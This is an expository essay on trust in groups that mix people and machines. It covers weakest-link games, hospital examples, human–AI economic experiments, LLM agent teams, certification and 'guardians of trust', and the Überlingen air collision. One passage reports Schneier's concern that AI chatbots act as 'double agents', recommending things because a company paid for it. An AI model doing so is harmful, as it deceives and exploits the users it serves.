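When the two researchers raised c from 5 to 99 percent of a, average effort in their groups of four fell from 4.9 to 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose a better form cut the cost of updating on the wards from half the benefit to a tenth. The manager would then need to trust the ninth ward at only 0.11 instead of 0.54, and redesigning the form may well be easier than repairing that ward's reputation.

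Hirshleifer was more optimistic about the weakest-link rule. Under the sum rule, people can leave the work to others and still share the benefit, but under the weakest-link rule, anyone who does less than the rest immediately lowers the result for everyone, including herself. He suggested that this is why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

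Moving in sequence probably helped their participants, though, because anyone who had seen the others' contributions didn't have to guess them. The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to leave the work to others, but each of the ten ward managers still has to worry that another manager won't do it.

### When one participant's checks apply to everyone

A distrusted participant can also affect the whole institution by prompting extra checks. Suppose the monitor at bed 4 gives wrong readings, and the hospital then makes nurses confirm every monitor's hourly reading by hand. If each check takes two minutes, checking twelve beds over a twelve-hour night takes 4.8 hours, a fifth of the combined working time of the two nurses on duty.

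Suppose 20 percent of the readings at bed 4 are wrong, and 1 percent of those at the other beds.

| Readings checked | Time per night | Wrong readings | Time per wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed 4 | 24 minutes | 2.4 | 10 minutes |
| The other eleven beds | 264 minutes | 1.3 | 200 minutes |

The nurses spend most of the time checking machines that nobody had complained about. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong reading. If a wrong reading leads to an hour of extra work on average, checking the monitor at bed 4 saves the nurses time, but checking the others takes more time than it saves. If a wrong reading could kill a patient, spending 200 minutes may be reasonable, but then the hospital should have been checking all the monitors before the one at bed 4 went wrong.

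How the participants' judgments are combined doesn't matter here. A court that decides by majority can still require all five judges to write longer opinions because one of them is careless. The distrusted participant's actual reliability doesn't matter either. If the hospital replaces the monitor at bed 4 but keeps the checking rule, nurses will still spend 4.8 hours a night on checks introduced because of the old monitor.

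Checks can also introduce errors. Suppose a check corrects 90 percent of bad work but spoils 2 percent of good work, perhaps by delaying it too long. It would raise one participant's reliability from 60 to about 95 percent, but lower another's from 99 to about 98 percent. At these rates, the check lowers the reliability of anyone who was already more than about 97.8 percent reliable.

Even so, institutions have reasons to apply the same checks to everyone. They may not know which participant is unreliable, and staff may resent a rule that singles out one colleague. Resentment isn't a concern with machines, so a hospital can more easily impose a check on one monitor than on one nurse.

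### Redundancy and exclusion

A hospital can assign a second participant to work on the weak one's task as well. If each independently has a 0.6 chance of success and one success is enough, the task succeeds with probability 0.84. In the product example, this raises the overall chance of success from 0.489 to 0.684, and a third such participant would raise it to 0.762.

Backups help only if they fail independently and someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. Two copies of the same program will usually fail on the same patient. Kremer's model rules out substituting quantity for quality, since two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. He is surely right about surgeons, but a second blood pressure reading can often make up for a poor first one.

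Another remedy is to exclude the weak participant. In Kremer's model, a weak worker could spoil so much of the others' work that a firm with good staff would lose money by employing him even for no wage, so such firms spend money on interviews to find someone as good as the rest. In the bed-planning example, if the hospital removed the distrusted ward from the scheme, a manager who trusted the other eight at 0.99 could expect to gain about 8.5 from high effort. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) found that players of a weakest-link game could reach full efficiency if they chose their own partners.

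But an institution decides which participants to exclude by how much it trusts them, and it may misjudge them. In the example, the hospital would have removed a ward that was going to update its figures every hour.

Under majority rule, excluding even a truly weak participant can be a mistake. If the court in the first example removed its weak judge and settled ties by tossing a coin, its accuracy would fall from 99.4 to 99.3 percent, because the weak judge is right 60 percent of the time and a coin only 50 percent.

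### Narrower roles and binding promises

A hospital that can't replace a weak participant may be able to put it where its mistakes do less damage. In one version of Kremer's model, workers do their tasks one after another and stop if they find a mistake. The best workers take the later stages because a mistake there destroys more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable.

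Suppose each of the five steps in the product example takes an hour. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.489 whichever step the weak participant does. If the weak participant goes last, the group spends an average of 9.3 hours on each success, because the mistake often comes after four hours of good work. If the weak participant goes first, the average is 6.6 hours. This gives a hospital ward a reason to let an unreliable program write the first draft of a treatment plan, but never the final version, provided somebody can spot a bad draft before building on it.

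Narrower roles can also reduce the harm done by wards' doubts about each other. Suppose each ward's payoff depended only on its own figures and those of wards that reported before it. The first ward would have nobody to doubt, so it would do best to choose 10. The second would know this and choose 10 too, and so on to the tenth. Doubts can reinforce each other only if the wards' payoffs depend on each other in a circle.

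Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose binding promises for cases where participants cannot avoid depending on one another. Each participant deposits money with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running. She commits to a rule for how much to invest, such as matching the lowest investment among the others, rather than choosing an amount. The contract searches for a set of investments that satisfies everyone's rules, then makes those investments and returns the unused deposits.

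A participant who promises to match the lowest investment can't lose by investing more than the others, so she no longer needs to trust them. If everyone makes this promise, it is kept when everyone invests the maximum, but also when everyone invests nothing. The theory assumes that participants count on the best of these outcomes. The promises therefore prevent doubts about others from doing harm, but they don't protect against real failure. If one participant commits to investing nothing whatever the others do, everyone who made the promise invests nothing as well. The promises are also harder to apply to a nurse's attention than to money, because money is much easier to deposit.

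### The hybrid confirmation tree

A tie-breaking rule can use a distrusted machine without giving it the power to decide alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies one such rule for decisions with two possible answers. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves every final answer.

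If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and all of them err independently, their formula for the tree's accuracy simplifies to

$$h^2 + 2h(1-h)m$$

The first term covers cases in which both people would be right, so the machine's answer makes no difference. The machine decides the result only when one person would be right and the other wrong. If each person is right 80 percent of the time, that happens in 32 percent of cases.

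| Machine's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Average number of people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 1.50 |
| 60% | 83.2% | 1.44 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 1.23 |

A majority vote of three such people would be right 89.6 percent of the time and need 2.32 people on average, if the third votes only when the first two disagree. The tree matches that accuracy with one fewer person on average when the machine is as accurate as one person. A machine that guesses at random wastes time but leaves the tree as accurate as a single person, and only a machine worse than chance would make it less accurate than that. With a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, the tree is more accurate than both the machine alone and the three-person majority, but a machine that is right 95 percent of the time would do better alone.

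Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine decisions. Two were about diagnosing skin cancer, two about forecasting world events, one about spotting deepfake videos and one about predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. For each case, the researchers combined the machine's answer with those of many pairs of people and recorded the decision the tree would have produced.

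The tree was more accurate than a majority of three people in all six data sets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets, and the tree needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. Berger and colleagues had set the machine's cut-off between the two answers to suit the tree, but the differences remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

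However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six sets. People also tended to err on the same cases, so a second person was less likely to correct the first. Berger and colleagues defend the tree by arguing that law, accountability and public trust often require a human decision. That argument is reasonable, but a hospital that accepts it should know how many correct diagnoses it would lose.

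The cut-off also lets a hospital choose which errors to avoid. If the machine labels every mole as cancer, one person's diagnosis of cancer is enough for that to be the final answer, as in a polyarchy. If it labels no mole as cancer, both people must diagnose cancer, as in a hierarchy. Cut-offs in between give a compromise that neither arrangement can offer.

The test couldn't show how people would behave as tie-breakers, because everyone in the data had answered without knowing about the tree. Suppose the second doctor can see which answer came from the machine and always sides with her colleague. The first doctor's answer then always stands, and accuracy stays at 80 percent however good the machine is. The hospital can prevent this by asking the second doctor for her own diagnosis before she sees either answer.

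## What happens when people and machines are put in the same group?

The managers in the bed-planning example stop updating their figures once they doubt one of the wards, and the calculation is the same if they doubt a program instead. Real people may respond differently to a machine. They might expect less of it than of a person who behaves the same way, or feel less obliged to do their own part when a machine is in the group. Researchers have tested this by putting people and programs into the same economic games. Some found that people cooperate less when a machine is involved, and others found no effect.

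### One bot among three people

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, report on 236 people who played a public goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to pay into a shared account. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player who contributed c<sub>i</sub> therefore ended the round with

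$$\text{payoff}_i = 100 - c_i + \frac{1.5}{4}(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

Each token a player contributes earns the group 1.5 tokens, but only 0.375 of that comes back to her. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 100. Someone who contributes nothing while the others give everything gets 212.5.

Each group of four players had three people and one bot. Some groups read on screen that the bot was a human, and others read that it was an AI. The bot followed one of three strategies, which the people didn't know about: it contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

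The label made almost no difference. Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to 30 to 40 over the ten rounds, as they usually do in this game. The two labels differed by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The test may somewhat understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that the three people in a group acted independently, although they reacted to the same results. If contributions within a group correlated at 0.5, the margin of error would be just over 5 tokens. A small effect is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

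More surprisingly, people contributed about as much with a bot that gave nothing as with one that gave everything, partly because players saw only the group's total and their own payoff after each round. If a player gives 40 tokens and the total is 120, the other three gave 80 between them. That could mean two people gave 40 each and a bot gave nothing, or all three gave about 27 each. She can't tell whether any member gave nothing, let alone which one.

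People also responded only weakly to what the others gave. In the statistical model, each extra token from the others in the previous round was associated with 0.14 more tokens from the participant. If that figure refers to the average of the other three players, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of 0 raises the average by 33 and a person's next contribution by about 5. With roughly 26 groups for each strategy, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The model's comparison of the strategies is less informative because it holds the others' contributions constant, which leaves out the main way a stingy bot would discourage people. The raw averages for each strategy don't have this problem, and they also largely overlapped.

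The free-riding bot hardly changed what people did, but it cost them a lot of money. If each of the three people gives 40 tokens, each ends the round with 142.5 tokens when the bot gives everything and 105 when it gives nothing.

The damage goes no further because the game adds the contributions together. Even with the free-riding bot, the three people do slightly better by giving 40 each than by giving nothing. If the game had instead paid each player 1.5 times the group's lowest contribution, a bot that gave nothing would have reduced that return to zero, and people who gave 40 would have ended each round with 60. Most of them would presumably have stopped contributing within a few rounds, however the bot was labeled.

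After the ten rounds, participants rated how much they trusted their group, and those who trusted it more had contributed more. This doesn't show that trust made them generous, because a round or two with a generous group could have raised both their trust and their contributions.

### Doing one's part for a machine

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, ran five studies with 7,917 people in which everyone knew which player was a bot. The main game has four roles. A helper receives money and either splits it equally with a beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A punisher watches and, if the helper keeps everything, can give up a quarter of her own money to make him lose half of his. A trustor then learns what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that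 player. The amount sent is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust fairly directly, because the trustor loses it if the recipient keeps everything.

Only people could be trustors, but a bot could take any other role. The table shows the results when the helper and the punisher were people and only the beneficiary changed.

| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
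|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share sent to a helper who did not share | 14% | 27% |
| Extra share sent to a punisher for punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People who refused to share with a bot lost less of other people's trust than those who refused to share with a person. Participants who could punish a refusal were less likely to do so when the recipient was a bot, and gained little trust if they did. Makovi and colleagues suggest that these effects reinforce each other, since people who expect neither punishment nor a bad reputation have less reason to share.

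Although a bot has no use for money, 59 percent of helpers gave it some. According to the researchers, people share with bots to show other people that they are trustworthy. A similar motive could affect the data that nurses enter into the ward's triage program. If a nurse forgets to tell the doctor about a falling blood pressure, her colleagues will probably criticize her. If she enters the same reading into the program three hours late, they may be more forgiving because the reading was meant for a program, although the patient is in just as much danger.

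The effect might be weaker on a ward, because there a patient depends on what the machine receives. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 people, who treated a machine considerably better when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. The paper also reviews the instructions of more than 160 studies, which differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. These differences alone may explain some of the disagreement between studies. For the triage program, the experiment suggests reminding nurses which patient a late reading could harm.

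People also trusted the bots themselves a little less. When a bot shared with a person, trustors sent it 45 points more, compared with 54 more for a human who shared. But bots that punished selfish helpers gained about as much trust as people who did (19 and 21 points).

Makovi and colleagues think that uncertainty about the rules explains part of the difference. In their third study, people who believed that most others thought helpers should share gave more credit to helpers who shared. Participants generally underestimated how many others held this view. In the last two studies, the researchers therefore told trustors how common it was, with mixed results. In one, the message increased the trust that bots gained by sharing with people, from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on people who shared with bots. In the other, it increased the trust that people gained by sharing with bots,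 from 37 to 46 points, but did not help the bots.

Both analyses also left out trustors who didn't believe the message. In the second study, the comparison group received no message, so the researchers could not remove its sceptics in the same way. Trustors who readily believe that most people favour sharing with bots may already have favoured it themselves. Telling a ward's staff that their colleagues take the program's data seriously is easy and might help, but these two studies are weak evidence that it would.

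### Playing with an AI in pairs

In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT make decisions on behalf of a real participant, who received the money, so that the way others treated the machine would affect a person. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games that test fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination.

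People still played less generously and less predictably when they knew the AI was deciding. Expected payoffs fell by about 6 percent on average. The loss ranged from 3 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 10 percent in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

The coordination game is the most relevant to trust. Both players win if they pick the same item from a list, so neither can gain by being selfish. Sixty-four percent of participants picked the most popular item when their partner was a person, and 57 percent did when it was the AI, possibly because they were unsure what the AI would pick. Across the five games, the losses were larger among people who found the AI's decisions hard to predict and smaller among those who considered AI trustworthy. Having used ChatGPT before did not significantly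 reduce the losses.

The loss disappeared when people didn't know whether their partner or the AI was deciding. They knew their partner could hand decisions to the AI, and partners did so 42 percent of the time, yet people played about as well as they did with a known human. The study's design may explain part of this difference. People who knew when the AI was deciding made two decisions in each game, one for a human partner and one for the AI, and being asked twice may have suggested to them that their answers should differ.

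If a hospital hid which recommendations came from the program and which came from a colleague, doctors couldn't learn where the program tends to go wrong, so they would be worse at judging which recommendations to trust.

The machine's own behaviour matters too. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. They knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The machines were language-model agents told to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents were told to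 balance their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, but less often with the selfish and the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents kept every promise, and people rated them as more trustworthy than humans but often exploited their cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, being sure that the other player will cooperate makes it safe to defect. In the bed-planning example, by contrast, a manager who is sure that the other wards will update their figures earns most by updating her own. More trust in a machine can therefore improve the result in one kind of group and leave it unchanged in another.

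Wang and colleagues report that their main results held when people weren't told what their partners were. This suggests that the cooperative agents did worse more because of how they behaved than because of their label. The researchers also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. But this finding combines results from three kinds of agent that also differed in other ways, so it doesn't justify designing a triage program to break its promises.

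### Why the experiments disagree

The most useful comparison for Mutzner's experiment is another public goods game, which Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play repeatedly in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. People cooperated less with partners they assumed to be machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with these partners, but only letting them do both closed the gap.

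Adding up the contributions helps explain why the free-riding bot did so little harm, but it can't by itself explain why the label had no effect on Mutzner's groups, because players pay into a common account in both experiments.

A better explanation is that the label's effect depends on whether people can treat the machine differently from the people around it. In Mutzner's game, a player who wants to give less to the bot has to give less to the whole group. For every token she keeps, the bot and the two other people each lose 0.375 tokens, so two thirds of the harm to others falls on humans. In the other experiments, a player can give less to the machine alone.

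| Experiment | Where the machine was | Could people treat it differently from people? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | One bot with three people | No | None detected |
| Makovi and colleagues, 2023 | One role in a chain of decisions | Yes | Less sharing with bots |
| Dvorak and colleagues | The only partner | Yes | Payoffs about 6% lower |
| Makovi and colleagues, 2025 | All the partners, as far as people assumed | Yes | Less cooperation, unless players could both reward and punish |

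This explanation fits the results, but no experiment in the table tested it by changing one feature at a time. Mutzner and colleagues favour a similar account, in which feedback about the total hides what each member does and the human majority protects the group from the machine penalty. They propose showing people each member's contribution and varying the number of machines. Either change to their game would be fairly easy.

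On most wards, staff know which alarm came from a monitor and which request came from a colleague, so they can do less for the machine. Mutzner's result applies better to an outcome like a hospital's average waiting time, which depends on dozens of people and programs whose individual effects nobody can see.

### A better player in a worse team

Mixed groups can have problems with coordination and effort as well as with people's attitudes towards machines. *Super Mario Meets AI* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly introduced automated players and new hires into teams that had to coordinate in a Nintendo Switch game. Replacing a human with an automated player lowered the team's performance, even though the AI was better at the game than people. Teams also had more coordination failures, less trust and less individual effort. Performance fell most in the short term and in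 teams with low or medium skill.

It is hard to say whether people tried less because they distrusted the automated player, or lost trust because they couldn't anticipate its moves. Either explanation would fit a loss that is largest at the start, since people can get used to a machine and learn how it plays over time.

Coordination can suffer in a mixed group even when people don't know that machines are present, and so can't distrust them. In *Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game* (Takko, Monsivais and colleagues, 2021), 30 people were placed in a network, ten in each of three colours. They swapped places with their neighbours to bring players of the same colour together. After four games, the researchers split them into two sets of 15 and filled the empty places with bots, without telling anyone. The all-human groups had earned the maximum number of points in every game.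 The mixed groups did worse, especially when every colour had five people and five bots.

The bots copied the behaviour of people in an earlier experiment, where everyone had worked towards complete clusters of ten. The new game already gave points for clusters of six, but the bots kept swapping as if they were still playing the earlier game, and broke up clusters that were earning points. The evidence is thin because there were only 13 games and the all-human games always came first, but the problem could easily occur in a hospital. A triage program may perfectly rank patients by how likely they are to get worse and still frustrate a doctor who wants to start with the patients she can help most.

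People and language models can also respond differently to the same information, as *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports from a traffic game. A nurse who predicts what the program will do by asking what she would do in its place may often be wrong. She may then think the program is unreliable when the mistake was in her prediction.

### A weak member in a team of language models

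It is easy to measure how much one weak member matters in a team of language models, because researchers can replace a single model with a worse one and rerun the project, which they can't do with an employee. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, built a software team of five agents and had it write the game Snake. A product manager set out the requirements, an architect designed the program, a project manager planned the work, an engineer wrote the code and a tester looked for faults. The researchers ran each version of the team about ten times and counted how many of six required functions worked.

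When all five agents ran a strong model, Qwen Plus, the team completed every function. Xu and colleagues then gave one agent at a time a weaker model, Qwen1.5 32b. The project failed completely when the engineer agent had the weaker model, while giving it to any other agent lowered the completion rate, but not to zero.

A weak tester also made the team look more efficient, because it sent less work back to the engineer. The team used less text for each line of code and cost less to run, but its game had more missing functions. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judged nurses by how little their checks of the triage program delayed the ward. It could then reward the nurse who checked least carefully.

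Some teams whose five agents all ran the same middling model did even worse. They wrote a lot of code at a seemingly efficient rate, but none of the required functions worked.

When several agents were weak, the team did worse than with any one of them alone. If P(m<sub>i</sub>) is the share of normal performance that remains when only member i is weak, Xu and colleagues found that the performance of a team with several weak members was close to the product:

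$$P(\text{team}) = \prod_i P(m_i)$$

Suppose a weak product manager alone reduces performance to 80 percent of normal, and a weak architect alone reduces it to 70 percent. For a team with both, the weakest-link rule predicts 70 percent, while multiplying the two figures gives 56 percent.

The evidence for the product formula is limited. The researchers added weak agents in a fixed order, with the engineer fourth and the tester last. For the completion rate, the formula necessarily fits the first team, which has only one weak member. It also predicts zero for the last two teams, because a weak engineer alone reduces the rate to zero. Only the teams with two and three weak members really test the formula, although Xu and colleagues report consistent results with other models.

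The least reliable member thus had a decisive effect in one role and a limited effect in the others. But the agents differed only in capability, not in how much they were trusted. A real engineer who distrusted the tester might ignore correct reports of faults, and the experiment did not include this behavior. The models are also old (Qwen1.5 dates from 2024), and Snake is a small project. The best model completed 95 percent of the functions alone, so the full team added only 5 percentage points.

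### Raising the stakes gradually

In a weakest-link game, people may hold back only because they expect others to. One remedy is to let the group practise when little is at stake. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (*One Step at a Time*, 2020) tested this with groups that played for 12 periods. In each period, every player contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If everyone contributed, each got back twice the stake; otherwise, those who had contributed lost their money.

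All the groups faced the same high stake in the last six periods, but not in the first six.

| First six periods | Groups in which everyone contributed in the final period |
|---|---|
| High stake from the start | 16.7% |
| Low stake, then a sudden jump | 33.3% |
| Stake rising a little each period | 61.1% |

As in the bed-planning example, a player needs the same confidence in the others whatever the stake. But she has less to lose when the stake is low, so she may be willing to contribute even if she is unsure of them. If they all contribute, she gains evidence about them that she would not have got by holding back.

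Practising at a low stake helped much less when the stake then jumped. A plausible reason is that people who have seen a colleague risk two points can't be sure she will risk fourteen. When the stake rises in small steps, each success is good evidence of what others will do in the next period. In a supplementary experiment, Ye and colleagues asked players how likely they thought the others were to contribute, and the answers changed with each result, as they should if this explanation is right.

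The players also carried some of their confidence into new groups. When the researchers mixed everyone, people from the groups with gradually rising stakes were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute than the others. They became less likely to contribute when their new partners let them down.

The ten wards could apply this by starting with a plan that covers only a few beds and adding more each week. But all of Ye's players were people, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradual steps would work as well with a program in the group. A person may hold back when the stakes are high because she has more to lose. That doesn't apply to a program, but it may make more mistakes on important cases if they are also harder. If a triage program has correctly ranked patients who need a dressing changed, nurses still know little about how it ranks patients who have just come back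 from surgery. The hospital would therefore have to increase the difficulty of the cases gradually, as well as their importance.

The other remedy is to let people choose their partners, which brought players to full efficiency in the weakest-link experiment by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel. That experiment also had only human players. In the experiments by Makovi, Dvorak and their colleagues, people treated a partner worse once they knew it was a machine, so players choosing partners in a mixed group might exclude a reliable program because of its label. An experiment could test this by offering people the same partner twice, with the same record of contributions, labeled once as human and once as AI.

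## How do institutions vouch for machines that their members cannot check?

A nurse who starts work on a ward can't choose its monitors the way players in some economic games can choose their partners. She will have relied on the monitors for hundreds of patients by the time she has seen enough readings to judge them. Until then she has only institutional assurance, such as the inspection sticker on each monitor and a law that makes somebody pay if one fails. To rely on these, she has to trust the inspector and the court, which she can't check either.

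### Certificates in place of acquaintance

In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker described how this kind of assurance came to replace acquaintance. *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) summarises her three ways of producing trust. Process-based trust comes from past dealings with a particular person or firm, or from their reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from similarity, such as a shared family background or ethnicity. Institutional-based trust comes from formal structures such as professional membership, bureaucracy, banking and legal regulation, and it works between strangers with nothing else in common.

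Zucker studied the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Immigration and internal migration brought strangers together, trade reached across longer distances, and firms grew, failed and changed hands quickly. Personal dealings could no longer produce enough trust, so formal structures had to produce more. The ward has changed in the same way. A nurse might once have known the technician who built and repaired the equipment, but she will probably never meet anyone who wrote the triage program.

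If the nurse never considered doing without the monitors, Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, would say that she has confidence in them rather than trust. In his terms, people have confidence when they expect something without considering an alternative, as when they leave the house every morning without a weapon. They trust when they see a risk and choose to take it, as when they hire a babysitter. The broader definition of trust used so far covers both, but the difference affects how people react to a failure. Those who chose to take the risk regret their choice, while those who had no choice blame the world outside. A hospital that gives nurses no say over its equipment should therefore expect them to blame the hospital when the equipment fails.

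Most people can't judge a whole system of certification, so they judge the parts of it they encounter. Anthony Giddens called these encounters "access points" in 1990. According to Möllering, patients come to trust or distrust medicine largely through the doctors, nurses and midwives who represent it. For a machine, the access point may be the vendor's technician or the person who answers a helpline. A reassuring technician can raise a nurse's trust in a bad monitor without either of them lying.

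Assurance can also be just for show. Möllering describes the organisation theorists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's argument that organisations adopt formal structures because others regard them as legitimate, then carry on working much as before. A hospital might set up a committee to oversee its triage program because other hospitals have one. An outsider could confirm that the committee exists without learning whether it has ever changed anything.

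### Who checks the checkers?

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) examines what can go wrong when people hand money, property or decisions to strangers whom they can neither instruct nor supervise. Some can't see what the stranger does, and others can but lack the expertise to judge it. To protect them, societies create what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, who write codes of conduct, license people to practise, carry out inspections and audits, and sell insurance that pays out if the other protections fail.

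The guardians are also strangers to the people they protect, and they know more than those people, work out of their sight, and have discretion that they can abuse. Shapiro pays particular attention to inspectors who are paid by those they inspect. A single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but unfavorable report can be "corporate suicide" for the firm. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the firms that rate them. Some swindlers seek out inspection because passing helps them sell, and they hope for an incompetent or corrupt inspector.

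To calculate the effect on a certificate, suppose 20 percent of the monitors that makers submit for certification are bad, and the inspector passes 95 percent of the good ones.

| Share of bad monitors that the inspector passes | Share of certified monitors that are bad |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 60% | 13.6% |

The nurse sees the same sticker in all three rows. She could adjust her trust if she knew which row applied to her ward, but to find out she would need a record of the inspector's mistakes, which an inspector has little reason to publish.

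Institutions can inspect their inspectors, but Shapiro thinks this leads to a spiral in which each failure produces another layer of guardians who must themselves be trusted. When she asks who guards the guardians, she answers, "Trust does." These safeguards also have drawbacks. Rotating staff makes collusion harder but loses experience, and heavier liability encourages doctors to order tests that protect the doctors more than the patients. Strict rules prevent some abuse but also stop good experts from using the judgement they were hired for.

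In Möllering's reading, Luhmann was less worried because he thought experts could maintain controls inside a system without needing an endless series of further controls on them. Möllering adds that the spiral starts only if people answer every doubt with another control, and that trust begins when they accept the assurance they have. A text on trust and accountability from the University of Cambridge likewise argues that all guarantees are incomplete and that "at some point we just have to trust". This is true, but a hospital can't use it to decide when to stop adding controls.

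*Guarding the Guardians* (Lie-Panis, 2026) offers a way out of the spiral. The people an institution guards can watch it in return, and its officers behave well because they care about their reputation. This seems right for a small community where everyone can see who harvests out of season, but it is much less convincing for software, whose users seldom see each other's results.

Shapiro has no data on how often guardians fail, and she admits that most probably resist temptation. Her argument is still useful for finding the weak points in a particular arrangement, because it draws attention to who pays the guardian, what the guardian can see, and who would find out if the guardian were wrong.

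### Can governments make AI trustworthy?

The security expert Bruce Schneier applies a similar analysis to AI in *AI and Trust* (2025). He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and technologies that make strangers behave predictably. Someone sending a parcel across town can rely on what she knows of a friend or on the postal service she pays for, but only the postal service can grow to cover the world.

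People often mistake companies for friends. Schneier expects AI to make this worse, because it talks like a person, has intimate information about its users and may leave them no alternative. He calls such systems "double agents". A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it suits the traveller or because a company paid for the recommendation, and the traveller can't tell which from the conversation. Since the market rewards companies for exploiting this confusion, he concludes that only government can make AI trustworthy. He wants it to require transparency, set minimum security standards and penalise the people and companies behind the AI, since they can respond to penalties. He also wants publicly built models to counterbalance corporate ones.

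One objection to holding a person legally responsible comes from *Trustworthy AI*, which Slosser, Aasa and Olsen wrote two years before Schneier's essay. Discussing the European Union's plan to have people oversee high-risk AI, they argue that trust depends on a relationship between humans that doesn't strictly carry over to machines, and that putting a person in charge of a machine's decisions doesn't make good decisions more likely. That person may follow the machine when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. Schneier's penalties would give a company a reason to prevent errors but wouldn't make its staff able to notice them.

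The larger difficulty is that a government is another guardian that must itself be trusted. Schneier concedes that governments struggle to regulate corporations, but he attributes this mostly to a lack of will. Even a determined regulator may depend on the company for everything it knows. Slosser and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, under which people can accept a public decision if they have grounds to think it is correct and can get it corrected when it is wrong. Three well-documented failures show how much the second condition matters.

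### Überlingen: two orders, eleven thousand metres up

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Part of his warning system and his main telephone lines were down for maintenance. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the planes would meet and told the Russian crew to descend.

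Both planes also carried a collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The two units exchange signals so that one plane climbs while the other descends. Seconds after the controller spoke, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the DHL crew received one to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Russian crew obeyed the controller. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The planes collided and all 71 people on board died.

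| Source the DHL crew follows | Source the Russian crew follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb | The planes separate |
| Controller: no instruction, so stay level | Controller: descend | The planes probably separate |
| TCAS: descend | Controller: descend | Both descend, as happened |

Either source might have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. Even if each crew's trust in its chosen source had been well calibrated, the planes would still have collided, because safety depended on both crews following the same source.

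In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators found that the Russian crew had acted against the TCAS order. But they also blamed international and national regulations and the manuals of manufacturers and airlines, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual described the controller's instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so a crew that had learned this had good reason to obey the controller.

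In October 2002, before publishing their final report, the investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization made this explicit in its procedures in November 2003. If TCAS and the controller conflict, the pilot follows TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. She tells the controller, who then stops giving that plane instructions to climb, descend or turn until the danger has passed.

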